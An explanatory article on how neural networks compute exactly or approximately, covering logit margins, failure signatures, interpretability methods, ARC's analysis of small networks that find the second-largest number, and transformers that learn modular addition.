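# Approximate and exact algorithms inside neural networks, and the errors that tell them apart

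## What it means for a network to compute something exactly or approximately

A neural network is a function made of a very large number of simple arithmetic steps. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training, in which a program runs the network on examples and adjusts the weights little by little until the answers improve. Some tasks have exactly one right answer, such as adding 36 and 59 to get 95. But training does not require the network to learn the addition method taught in school. The network may learn a procedure that is right for every pair of numbers, one that comes close, or one that works only on sums like those in the training examples. Researchers try to find out which it learned by analyzing its mistakes and by studying the computation inside it, which is called mechanistic interpretability.

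### From an input to an answer

Large language models are transformers, a type of network that works on sequences. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which can be words, fragments of words or single characters. For example, "Colosseum" takes up four tokens in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026, *PatchLens*). The network then turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position.

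The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. Attention moves information between positions. A feed-forward network then works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, sets negative entries to zero and multiplies by a second matrix. Each part adds its result to the vector it receives, and the running total at a position is called the residual stream, so a late layer can use what a much earlier one added.

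Attention rests on a weighted average. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, set out the formulas. From each position's vector the network computes a query, a key and a value. The attention score of position j for position i is the dot product of query i with key j, divided by the square root of the key's length. The softmax function turns the scores a₁, …, aₙ into positive weights that sum to one:

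softmax(a)ᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₙ))

Position i then receives the average of all the values, weighted by these numbers. Scores of 3, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Tripling the scores raises the largest weight to 0.997, but no finite scores can raise it to 1, so every position that attention can reach gets at least a small weight. In models that generate text, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions.

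After the last layer, one more matrix turns the final vector into a score, called a logit, for each possible answer. The simplest rule is to output the answer with the highest logit. Chatbots often apply softmax to the logits instead and draw at random from the resulting probabilities. To produce longer text, the system appends the new token to the input and runs the network again.

A network turns a continuous calculation into a definite answer by picking the highest logit. The margin is the right answer's logit minus the highest logit among the other answers. Disturbances inside the network don't change the answer as long as the margin stays above zero.

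### Estimating a sum and rounding it

Suppose a network adds two whole numbers by forming an internal estimate of their sum and rounding it to the nearest whole number. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than 0.4 for any pair of inputs. For 36 + 59, the estimate lies between 94.6 and 95.4, so the network always answers 95, even if no number inside it ever equals 95.

If the estimate can be off by up to 0.6, rounding it usually still gives the correct sum, but an estimate of 95.55 for a sum of 95 rounds to 96. If the errors are spread evenly between −0.6 and +0.6, one sum in six is wrong, always by exactly one.

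The logits give the same result. Let each candidate answer k have the logit −(k − s)², where s is the estimate. If s overshoots the true sum by e, the right answer has a logit of −e² and the next number up has −(1 − e)². The margin between them is therefore 1 − 2e, which is 0.2 for an error of 0.4 and −0.2 for an error of 0.6. The network is right on every input only if its largest error is below 0.5. Halving the average error doesn't guarantee this, because one input may still produce an error of 0.51.

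An exact algorithm gives the correct answer on every input in a stated domain, such as "all pairs of two-digit numbers" or "all strings of up to 1,000 tokens". The domain is part of the claim. An approximate algorithm comes close to the correct answer, or is correct on most inputs, without being correct on all of them. By these definitions, the network that errs by at most 0.4 adds exactly, even though its internal computation is approximate.

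In *Beyond Statistical Learning*, György, Lattimore and colleagues (2025) distinguish exact learning from ordinary training by loss, which in the simplest case is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Ordinary training aims for a low average loss over inputs drawn in the same way as the training examples, while exact learning requires a low loss even on the worst input. With the simple loss, a network that fails on one input in a million has an average loss near 0 but a worst-case loss of 1.

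Some networks may not follow a general procedure at all. A heuristic is a simple rule that favours certain answers when the input fits a pattern, but is not sufficient alone. For example, a heuristic for addition might raise the logit of every answer that ends in 5 when the two numbers end in 6 and 9, which does not distinguish between 85, 95 and 105. Many such rules may together single out one answer, and researchers call this a bag of heuristics.

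A memorised table, by contrast, stores a separate answer for each input. *Quantifying The Limits of AI Reasoning* (Kratsios, Zvigelsky and Hart, 2025) shows how to build one as a network with a spike at each possible input, where the spike's height is the stored answer. A complete table is exact but enormous, except on small domains. A table of sums needs 10,000 entries for two numbers below 100 and about 10²⁰ for two ten-digit numbers.

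A network's failure signature is the pattern of which inputs it gets wrong and which wrong answers it gives. Different procedures can leave very different signatures at the same accuracy. A near miss is a wrong answer close to the right one, and what counts as close depends on how distance is measured. If the correct sum is 36 + 59 = 95, the answer 96 is off by one. The answer 85, which comes from forgetting to carry the 1, is off by ten but has only one wrong digit. On a clock face numbered 0 to 11, the numbers 11 and 0 are neighbours, although they differ by 11 in ordinary arithmetic.

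### Three situations with similar test scores

People use "approximate" for at least three different states of affairs, and a high test score fits all of them.

In the mildest form of approximation, the internal numbers are inexact but the final choice is right on every input. Real transformers store their internal numbers with 16 bits or even 8, often with little effect on performance, so some error is nearly always present. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought*, Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) prove that such errors can be harmless through a whole network. They start from an idealised transformer whose internal values are all −1, 0 or 1, then swap in softmax attention and rounded arithmetic. After each attention step, an extra feed-forward step maps anything within ¼ of −1, 0 or 1 back to that value. This keeps the errors from accumulating,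 so the network outputs the same tokens as the ideal one.

Guarantees of this sort can fail as the input grows. In *The Transformer Cookbook*, Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025) consider attention that retrieves a stored 0 or 1 from one of N positions. If that position's score exceeds all others by a gap γ, the retrieved value is off by at most 2N·exp(−γ). A gap of log(8N), about 9 for 1,000 tokens, reduces this bound to ¼, so a feed-forward step can then round the value correctly. With the same gap at 10,000 tokens, the bound rises to 2.5, which is too large to guarantee correct rounding. This weakening of a signal as attention averages over more tokens is called attention dilution.

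Other procedures fail only on a small set of inputs that someone can describe. György and colleagues compare two rules for a pair of whole numbers, "is the left at least as large as the right?" and "is the left larger than the right?" The rules disagree only when the numbers are equal. With random 16-bit numbers, that happens once in 65,536 pairs on average, so a test on 10,000 random pairs has about one chance in seven of including such a case. A network that has learned the wrong rule will therefore most likely answer every test question correctly. Better training methods can't solve the problem while the examples are random. A theorem in the same paper shows that, with fewer than 32,768 random examples, any learning method will fail to identify at least one of the two rules with a probability of at least a quarter. Still, an engineer who knows that the network always answers "no" for equal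 pairs can add a check for them and trust the network's other answers.

Some procedures match their target only on inputs like the training data. In *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) trained two-layer transformers to take a graph of 20 points and the links between them, and mark whether a path joins each pair of points. The models were almost perfect on fresh random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, or of two separate groups with every point linked to every other in its group, the share of graphs they got entirely right fell to nearly zero. Ye and colleagues attribute this to a heuristic that counts links and treats two points as probably connected if each has many. This is usually right in a random graph. But in two separate, fully linked groups, all points have the same number of links, so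 the count cannot distinguish one group from the other.

The border between these last two cases depends partly on what people know. Once someone has identified the link-counting heuristic, people can describe its failures too. Before that, they can't foresee those failures from the test score.

### What weights can hold and what training finds

Neural networks can compute some operations exactly, even though they are built from continuous arithmetic. Yang and colleagues list operations that a feed-forward layer can carry out exactly, including addition, subtraction, taking the larger of two numbers and any logical function of a set of bits. They classify multiplication of two arbitrary numbers as approximate. They also classify comparisons as approximate, because a continuous function cannot jump from 0 to 1 and must rise over a short interval instead. But if the inputs are whole numbers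 and this interval lies between two consecutive ones, no input falls inside it and the comparison is exact. Kratsios and colleagues show how to replace each elementary step of an algorithm with a small network that does the same step. On a digital computer, where all numbers have finite precision, the assembled network reproduces the algorithm without error.

What a transformer can compute depends on how much intermediate work it writes out. According to results surveyed by Kolaitis and Sengupta, a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic precision that answers immediately can compute no more than logic circuits of fixed depth. One that first writes out intermediate tokens, known as chain-of-thought, can compute much more. Brösamle and Eckstein prove that it can simulate any Turing machine, the standard abstract model of a computer, up to a number of steps fixed in advance,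 and that the network's depth and width need to grow only logarithmically with that number.

Training may never find an exact solution, even when the weights can hold one. For graph connectivity, Ye and colleagues prove that a simplified transformer with L layers can be exact whenever no shortest path is longer than 3^L links, which is 9 for two layers. The chains of ten points have nine links, just within that limit, but the trained two-layer models still failed on them. In a starker case cited by György and colleagues, Guy Van den Broeck started a transformer from weights that solved a logical reasoning problem exactly, and further training on instances of that problem could destroy the exactness. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge for their field is to connect theorems about what transformers can express with the behaviour of trained ones.

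### Tools for looking inside

Researchers usually present their findings as a circuit, the part of a network that they propose is responsible for one behaviour. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the standard picture, in which each node is either a feed-forward block or an attention head, one of several attention computations that run in parallel in a layer. Lines show where one node's output can reach another through the residual stream, and the circuit is the sparse set of nodes and lines behind the behaviour. A circuit makes a claim like "this network adds by carrying" specific enough to check, but it does not by itself establish whether the network is exact. If the circuit agrees with the network on 98 sums out of 100, the other two may involve parts that the researchers left out. Error reproduction is a more demanding test that measures the share of the network's wrong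 answers that the proposed explanation also produces.

Ablation means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of the field, lists the usual substitutes: zeros, an average, random values, or values from a different input. If accuracy collapses, the part mattered on those inputs, but this doesn't show what it computed. If accuracy holds, the part may still matter, because another part can do the same job or because the margin was large enough to keep the answers correct. An ablation that cuts every margin from 0.8 to 0.1 doesn't change accuracy, so it is useful to measure margins too. The substitute values may also put the network into states that never occur in normal use. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some methods do this, and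 suggests that conclusions drawn from them may be unreliable.

Activation patching copies an internal state from one run into another. Lincroft and colleagues explain it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again, replacing the vector at one layer and position with the corresponding vector from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer changes from Rome to Paris, that vector was enough to carry the difference between the two prompts. The same method works on sums. If a vector from 36 + 49 changes the answer to 36 + 59 from 95 to 85, it carries what distinguishes the tens digits. A result for one pair of prompts may not hold for others. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, also warn of pitfalls in choosing what to measure.

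A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read some quantity from a network's internal activity, as Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a form the probe can extract, but testing whether the network uses it requires an intervention such as patching. *On the data requirements of probing* (2022) raises another problem, which is that a large probe may learn the task itself. Given vectors that hold 36 and 59 separately, a big enough probe can add the numbers itself and report a sum that the network had not yet computed. Weak probes can also mislead, since a reading that is off by 0.6 may reflect the probe's error and not the network's.

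## Finding the second-largest number: a network whose distance from exactness can be calculated

Researchers can calculate the error rate of a small enough network from its weights alone. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does theoretical research on AI safety, has done this for a network with 10 weights. The network belongs to *AlgZoo*, a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 weights that ARC released in January 2026 as test cases for researchers who hope to understand neural networks completely.

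ARC described its analysis of three networks from the collection, all trained to read a sequence of numbers and give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent networks, which read one number at a time and carry information forward in a short list of values called the hidden state. Each value in the list is a neuron. For a sequence x₀, …, xₙ₋₁, the network computes:

h₀ = 0

hₜ₊₁ = ReLU(R·hₜ + u·xₜ), for t = 0, …, n − 1

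logits = V·hₙ

ReLU sets negative values to zero. The column of weights u multiplies the new number, the matrix R multiplies the old hidden state, and the matrix V turns the final hidden state into one logit per position. The network uses the same u and R at every step. With d neurons and n positions, it has d + d² + nd weights.

| Numbers in the sequence | Neurons | Weights | Accuracy after training | Accuracy of ARC's hand-built version |
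|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | about 99.992% | 100% |
| 3 | 4 | 32 | 98.5% | 99.99% |
| 10 | 16 | 432 | 95.3% | 99% (with 22 neurons) |

These accuracies are for random numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve centred on 0.

### Ten weights, step by step

With two numbers, the second-largest is the smaller one, so the network should output "position 0" when x₀ < x₁ and "position 1" when x₀ > x₁. Let Δ be the logit for position 1 minus the logit for position 0. The network is right when Δ has the same sign as x₀ − x₁.

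ARC first rescaled the neurons so that the two weights in u are +1 and −1. This doesn't change the network's output, because doubling everything that enters a neuron is cancelled by halving everything that leaves it. After rescaling, the rows of R are (−p, q) and (r, −s), where p and s lie between 0 and 1 and q and r are at least 1. The signs in V mean that Δ = B·(second neuron) − A·(first neuron), for some positive A and B.

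Suppose x₀ is positive. After the first step the hidden state is (x₀, 0), and after the second it is

(ReLU(x₁ − p·x₀), ReLU(r·x₀ − x₁)).

Each neuron outputs either zero or a weighted sum of the inputs, so Δ is piecewise linear, with one linear formula in each of three regions.

| Value of x₁ | Neurons above zero | Δ |
|---|---|---|
| below p·x₀ | second | B·(r·x₀ − x₁) |
| between p·x₀ and r·x₀ | both | (Ap + Br)·x₀ − (A + B)·x₁ |
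| above r·x₀ | first | −A·(x₁ − p·x₀) |

Δ is always positive in the top row, where x₁ is smaller than x₀, and always negative in the bottom row, where x₁ is larger. The network is therefore right throughout both regions, and the exact values of the weights don't matter there.

Only the middle region contains the line x₀ = x₁, where the right answer changes. Δ changes sign in the right place there only if the two coefficients are equal, which requires Ap + Br = A + B. For negative x₀ there are three similar regions, and the middle one requires Aq + Bs = A + B. ARC found that both pairs of coefficients in the trained network agree to about 1 part in 2,048 (2¹¹).

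The error rate can be calculated from this mismatch. On a plane with axes x₀ and x₁, the correct boundary is a diagonal line of slope 1. The slope of the network's boundary differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, so the two lines meet at an angle of about 1/4,096 radians. The errors lie between the lines, in one thin wedge where both numbers are positive and another where both are negative. Together the wedges span about 1/2,048 of a radian out of a full circle of 2π. Two independent Gaussian numbers are equally likely to point in any direction on this plane, so the error rate is about 1/(2π × 2,048), or 1 in 13,000. ARC ran the network and measured an error rate very close to this.

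An exact solution is available with the same ten weights. ARC sets p, q, r and s to 1 and every entry of V to +1 or −1:

u = (+1, −1), R = rows (−1, +1) and (+1, −1), V = rows (+1, −1) and (−1, +1)

The final hidden state is then (ReLU(x₁ − x₀), ReLU(x₀ − x₁)), and the logits are x₁ − x₀ and x₀ − x₁. For the inputs 3 and 5, the logits are 2 and −2, so the network correctly picks position 0. It picks the correct position for every pair of unequal numbers.

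Training came close to this kind of solution but left a small mismatch. One likely reason is that the training loss depends on the probability the network assigns to the right answer. When two numbers are nearly equal, the network assigns each position a probability of about one half, whichever side of the boundary the pair falls on. Removing the last 1/2,048 of mismatch would therefore barely reduce the loss, even though it would remove every error.

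### Which pairs fail

Suppose that, for positive numbers, the coefficient of x₀ is larger than that of x₁ by 1 part in 2,048. The network then gives the wrong answer whenever x₁ is larger than x₀ by less than about 0.05%. It wrongly picks 2.0005 as the smaller number in the pair (2, 2.0005), but gets (2, 2.002) right. Only the ratio of the two numbers matters, so it also fails on (0.002, 0.0020005). It never fails if the numbers have opposite signs.

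When the network chooses the wrong position, the number there is still within about 0.05% of the correct one. By the definitions used here, the network is an approximate algorithm on all pairs of numbers and an exact one on pairs that differ by more than, say, 0.1%. Its exactness on those pairs follows from the weights, so it doesn't depend on how many pairs were tested.

The figure of 1 in 13,000 holds only for the Gaussian inputs. If the network compared measurements that always agree to within 0.01%, with the larger equally likely to come first, it would be wrong about half the time.

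### Two tests of an explanation

ARC considers an explanation of a network's performance complete only if it leads to a number. It asks for a mechanistic estimate, meaning one that is deduced from the network's structure. Testing the network on random inputs, or sampling, also gives an estimate of its accuracy, but only by assuming that the untested inputs resemble the tested ones. ARC's *Competing with sampling* illustrates the difference with a network that takes strings of n bits. Suppose a rough analysis suggests that the network's average output is 0, but it outputs 1 on all hundred strings tested. Sampling would put the average at 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2ⁿ, because nothing known about the structure links those hundred strings to the rest.

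ARC judges such estimates in two ways. One is to compare their squared error with the amount of computation they use, taking random sampling as the benchmark. For a network that is right 95.3% of the time, an accuracy estimate from 1,000 random tests is typically off by about 0.7 percentage points. A mechanistic method that uses the same amount of computation should do at least as well. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC adds random noise to the weights, enough to change the accuracy noticeably, and averages the squared error over many noisy copies.

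The 10-weight network passes easily. A handful of operations gave its accuracy to within 1 part in 13,000. Random testing would have taken tens of thousands of tests to match that, and over a million to estimate the error rate to within 10%.

This advantage matters most for rare failures. In an example from ARC, a model causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the combined probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each condition's probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

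The other test, surprise accounting, measures how much coincidence an explanation leaves unexplained. ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* defines the total as the surprise of the explanation itself plus the surprise that remains once the explanation is known. One bit is the surprise of correctly calling a fair coin toss. ARC's example is a logic circuit with 8 true-or-false inputs that always outputs TRUE. With no explanation, this is as surprising as correctly calling 256 coin tosses, one for each possible input, so the total is 256 bits. Noticing that the last gate is an OR adds 1 bit for the explanation, but an OR of random inputs is true three-quarters of the time, so the total drops to about 107 bits. The full explanation is that one half of the circuit is the exact negation of the other, so one of them must be true. Checking this gate by gate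 brings the explanation to 23 bits, with no surprise remaining.

For the 10-weight network, ARC counts about 40 bits:

- 14 bits for the signs of the ten weights and for whether each of the four weights in R is larger or smaller than 1 in size
- 4 bits for which coefficient is larger in each of the four outer regions
- 22 bits for the two near-equalities, at 11 bits each

ARC considers a network fully understood when this total is no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select its weights. It says that 40 bits "plausibly matches" that number, since training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. This conclusion is less certain than the error calculation, because ARC did not measure the amount of optimisation separately.

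### Three numbers, then ten

Analyzing the smallest network means checking its linear regions one by one. The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of steps, so this method soon takes more computation than sampling and requires more bits than the weights contain.

The 32-weight network reads three numbers. ARC reduced the work of estimating its accuracy by using approximate symmetries, which let one calculation stand in for several similar ones. It produced two estimates, which use different symmetries and take different amounts of computation. Both roughly match the efficiency of sampling. ARC thinks it more or less fully understands this network, but is less sure than for the smaller one. The analysis also led to a better, hand-built set of weights, which is still not exact but cuts the error rate from 1.5% to about 0.01%.

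The 432-weight network reads ten numbers, and ARC looked for neurons with a recognisable meaning instead of going through regions. Neurons 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far. If their sum is M when a new number x arrives, they become approximately:

neuron 2 = M

neuron 4 = ReLU(x − M)

The second value is the amount by which x raises the maximum, so the new sum is the larger of M and x. For the sequence 3, 5, 4, the pair goes from (0, 3) to (3, 2) to (5, 0), and the sums are 3, 5 and 5. The maximum starts at 0, so negative numbers never change it.

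Three other neurons build on this pair. Neuron 7 holds the maximum so far minus the latest number. Neuron 6 holds the same quantity but leaves the second-latest number out of the maximum, and neuron 1 leaves out the third-latest. ARC calls these "leave-one-out maximum" features. They are useful because removing a number lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest, and the maximum then falls to the second-largest value. In the example, the maximum is 5 with all three numbers and 4 without the 5. A full set of these features gives the value of the second-largest number and the position of the largest, but the network still has to find the position of the second-largest.

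ARC used the idea to build a network by hand that computes all ten leave-one-out maximums and is right 99% of the time. It needs 22 neurons (726 weights), while the trained network has 16, so it isn't simply a tidied version of the trained network. ARC could not match most of the trained neurons to hand-built ones. Five of the trained neurons have few strong connections, which made them readable, but most of the other 11 are densely connected.

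The formulas for the five readable neurons are also only approximate. The discrepancies grow as the neurons become more complex, but ARC did not work out how large they are. In the 10-weight network, a discrepancy of 1 part in 2,048 accounted for every error, so an analysis that leaves out such discrepancies cannot explain why this network is right 95.3% of the time rather than 99% or 90%. ARC has set an open challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights as efficiently as sampling does, and would regard success as a major breakthrough.

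### Later attempts on the 432-weight network

Two readers took up the challenge in replies to ARC's post on the forum LessWrong. One studied neurons 1, 6, 7 and 8 and found that their inputs closely follow a weighted sum of the largest and second-largest numbers so far, with weights that depend on how long ago the largest appeared. This formula accounts for 99.2% of the variation, though only about 95% on some subsets of the data. The reader had not yet worked out how the network tracks the second-largest number's position.

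The other reader, Martin Keane, focused on position and found that the hidden state follows a spiral as the sequence goes on. Its direction therefore shows how long ago a number arrived, and the output weights convert this direction into a position. A smaller shift, about a quarter of the size, separates sequences in which the largest number comes first from those in which the second-largest does. Disabling almost any neuron badly hurt accuracy, so few neurons are redundant.

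Keane also set every input except the two largest to zero, and accuracy rose to 100%. This suggests that the errors come from the other eight numbers. They may disturb the hidden state, or one of them may be so close to the second-largest that the network confuses the two. The experiment removes both possible causes at once, so we can't use it to distinguish between them.

Another commenter asked Keane to use the account to estimate the network's accuracy, deducing the patterns from the weights rather than just observing them. In response, Keane worked out which neurons ReLU sets to zero at each step. Once those are known, the rest of the calculation is linear and reduces to a single matrix for each pair of positions. But the resulting formula includes only the two largest numbers, and the network makes no mistakes when those are the only inputs, so the formula reproduces none of the errors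 the network makes on ordinary sequences.

ARC's later results are mostly about networks with random weights. In 2026, ARC reported a method that estimates the average output of random feed-forward networks more efficiently than sampling. One ARC researcher wrote that ARC did not yet fully understand a single non-trivial case of structure that a network has learned in training. ARC says recurrent networks are likely to be harder still, because reusing the same weights at every step lets complex structure arise more easily.

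## Addition on a circle: right answers from approximate parts

Researchers understand networks trained on modular addition far better than ARC's 432-weight network, although many of these networks have hundreds of times as many weights. Modular addition works like adding hours on a clock. When a total reaches a fixed number, called the modulus, counting starts again from 0. With modulus 59, 40 + 25 gives 6. There are only 59 × 59 = 3,481 pairs of inputs, so researchers can test a network on every one.

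The network receives each number as a separate token that doesn't encode the number's size. The input doesn't show that 7 comes after 6, for example, so the network has to learn from the training examples how the 59 tokens are related.

### The clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add with modulus 113. They used 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs, and the network eventually got almost all the others right too, after a long delay that researchers call grokking. Inside, it turned each number a into a point on a circle, a layout that also turns up in large language models:

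(cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πf/113

The whole number f, called the frequency, is how many times the numbers from 0 to 112 wind around the circle. Consecutive numbers are neighbours at frequency 1 and 14 places apart at frequency 14.

To add a and b, the network combines the coordinates of their two points:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)·cos(wb) + cos(wa)·sin(wb)

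This gives the point for a + b. A full turn leads back to the start, so sums that differ by the modulus land on the same point. The last matrix compares the new point with the point for each candidate answer c, which gives cos(w(a + b − c)). This cosine has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer. Researchers now call this procedure the clock.

The network ran the procedure at five frequencies at once (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the results. If all the waves have the same height and the modulus is n, the score of candidate c is

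score(c) = Σ cos(2πf(c − a − b)/n), summed over the learned frequencies f

All the waves peak together at the right answer, and elsewhere they tend to cancel.

The trained network follows these formulas only approximately. At frequency 52, for example, it multiplies the cosine term of the first identity by 60.5 and the sine term by 65.5, although the two should be equal. The five waves together explain 95% of the variation in the logits. When Nanda and colleagues replaced the logits with the fitted waves, the loss on unseen pairs fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The remaining 5% therefore looks more like noise than a second method. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network to guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance.

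### The pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, found another procedure in transformers whose attention is constant, so that it always gives both inputs the same weight. The clock needs to multiply the coordinates of one input by those of the other, and attention normally helps with this. With constant attention, the network averages the two points instead. Their midpoint is

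cos(w(a − b)/2) · (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

All pairs of inputs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre of the circle. A midpoint's distance from the centre depends only on the difference between the inputs. The network can therefore find the sum by identifying the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza.

The midpoint's angle is only half of what the network needs for its final comparison, so the feed-forward layer has to double it. It can do this with absolute values, which are easy to build from ReLU, because |cos t| − |sin t| is roughly cos 2t. This shortcut is off by up to 0.17, but trained networks combine more terms. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) explains the layer as numerical integration, in which the outputs of many neurons approximate an integral, much as thin strips approximate an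 area. The score at one frequency is then about

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The first factor is the pizza algorithm's weakness, because it is zero when the inputs are on opposite sides of the circle. On an ordinary clock face, 1 + 7 is 8 and 2 + 8 is 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the two sums. With modulus 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but at frequency 1 a pair that differs by 29 keeps only 2.7% of the signal.

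Using several frequencies solves this, since numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues tested this by removing circles from a pizza network. With one circle left, accuracy was 32.8%, and it dropped to zero at certain differences between the inputs. With three circles left, accuracy was 91.4%, and the intact network scored 100%. A clock network scored 100% with only three circles. The pizza network's characteristic errors therefore appear only when circles are removed, not in normal use.

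### Exact and approximate cosets

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem.

The exact Chinese remainder theorem lets people split a calculation with a large modulus into several with smaller ones. The paper's example uses modulus 91, which is 7 × 13. Suppose the answer leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13. The first remainder narrows the answer down to 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, and the second to 10, 23, 36, 49 and so on. Each of these sets of evenly spaced numbers is called a coset. Only one number from 0 to 90, 10, is in both. The theorem guarantees a single answer in that range as long as no two of the smaller moduli share a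 factor greater than 1.

With modulus 91, a wave of frequency 13 can pick out a coset because it repeats every 7 numbers, so it has the same height at 3, 10, 17 and so on. With modulus 59, which is prime, no wave repeats before it has passed through all 59 numbers. A wave of frequency 11 that peaks at 10 reaches its full height nowhere else, but it comes very close at 26 and 53. These are 16 places from 10 in either direction, and 16 × 11 = 176 is one short of 177, which is three full turns. The next highest points are 42 and 37.

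McCracken and colleagues call such a run of neighbours on the wave's circle an approximate coset. If d is the number of places that corresponds to one step around that circle, an approximate coset around c is

{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}, with every number reduced by the modulus

When f has no common factor with n, d is the number for which f·d leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n. For f = 11 and n = 59, d is 43, and adding 43 is the same as going back 16 places. With k₁ = k₂ = 2, the approximate coset around 10 is {42, 26, 10, 53, 37}.

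Two exact cosets can together rule out every wrong answer, because a number is either in a coset or not. The network instead adds up the heights of waves, which fall gradually from their peaks, so it is not intersecting sets.

The researchers first looked for the exact theorem. With modulus 66, which has several factors, networks preferred frequencies that produce exact cosets. But they often learned only one of these, alongside others that don't divide the modulus, and neurons using the two kinds of frequency looked alike. In a broader test, the researchers replaced neurons with fitted waves, and accuracy stayed at 100% across a wide range of training settings.

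They also prove that first-layer neurons are active only on approximate cosets. But a wave is positive along one unbroken stretch of its circle, and any such stretch counts as an approximate coset, so every sinusoidal function satisfies the theorem, as they acknowledge. The measurements showing that the neurons compute waves are more informative.

### Near misses with modulus 59

The sum 30 + 29 is 0 modulo 59. With frequency 1 alone, the right answer, 0, gets a score of 1. The highest-scoring wrong answers, 1 and 58, each get cos(2π/59), or about 0.994, so the margin is only about 0.006.

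Adding frequency 11 changes both the margin and the strongest rivals:

| Candidate | Steps from 0 at frequency 1 | Steps from 0 at frequency 11 | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 2.000 |
| 1 or 58 | 1 | 11 | 1.383 |
| 5 or 54 | 5 | 4 | 1.772 |
| 16 or 43 | 16 | 1 | 0.862 |

The strongest rivals are now 5 and 54, which are fairly close to 0 on both circles. The margin is about 0.23, forty times as large as before. If a small disturbance caused an error, the network would most likely answer 5 or 54, even though 1 is numerically closer to 0. Which errors are most likely depends on the frequencies the network happened to learn, because they determine which answers are close together on its circles. For the five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found, with equal weights, the strongest rivals are 16 places from the right answer and the margin is about 2.4 out of 5.

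In modular multiplication, neighbours on the circle can be even further apart in ordinary counting. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) found that a transformer turned multiplication into addition by using discrete logarithms, which write each number as a power of a fixed base. With modulus 59 and base 2, the powers run around the circle as 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 5, 10 and so on, where 5 follows 32 because 64 is 5 more than 59. The neighbours of 32 are therefore 16 and 5, so an answer that is one step off could be 27 away in ordinary counting.

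### How many frequencies give a safe margin

McCracken and colleagues estimate how many frequencies a network needs if it picks them at random. With m frequencies of equal weight, the right answer scores m. The goal is a margin above δm, where δ is a fraction between 0 and 1, with a probability of at least ρ. According to their theorem, this holds if

m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The number of frequencies required grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. A wrong answer scores nearly as high as the right one only if the two are close on most of the circles, and each additional random circle rules out a sizeable share of the wrong answers that remain. For δ = 0.5, doubling the modulus therefore adds fewer than two required frequencies.

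For modulus 113, with δ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.9, the bound is 12.67/0.838, or about 15.1, so the network would need 16 frequencies. The network that Nanda and colleagues analysed used five, and similar networks typically learn between three and seven. Its five frequencies give a margin of 0.48m, almost the margin the theorem gives for 16 random ones. Training may have found an unusually good set, or the bound may be loose, but one network isn't enough to tell which.

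Weaker requirements bring the formula much closer to practice. With δ ≈ 0.156 and ρ = 0.5, it reduces to m > ln n, so the bound for modulus 113 is about 4.7. But the authors say it isn't clear which values of δ and ρ best describe real networks, so this match is weak evidence. The evidence for the rate of growth is better, because logarithmic curves closely fit the number of frequencies that networks learned for moduli up to several thousand.

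The formula is an estimate rather than a strict guarantee, and it is labelled a heuristic in the appendix. Its proof replaces each cosine with the first terms of its series, which overstates the margin. The formula also concerns how safe the margin is, not whether the answer is correct. A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, provided it has no common factor with the modulus, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks rarely learn solutions with such thin margins.

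### One algorithm or several

Zhong and colleagues consider the clock and the pizza different algorithms. In their constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the logits at each frequency, and the clock formula about 75%. When they varied attention strength across many networks, they saw a sharp transition from one algorithm to the other, with some possible hybrids in between.

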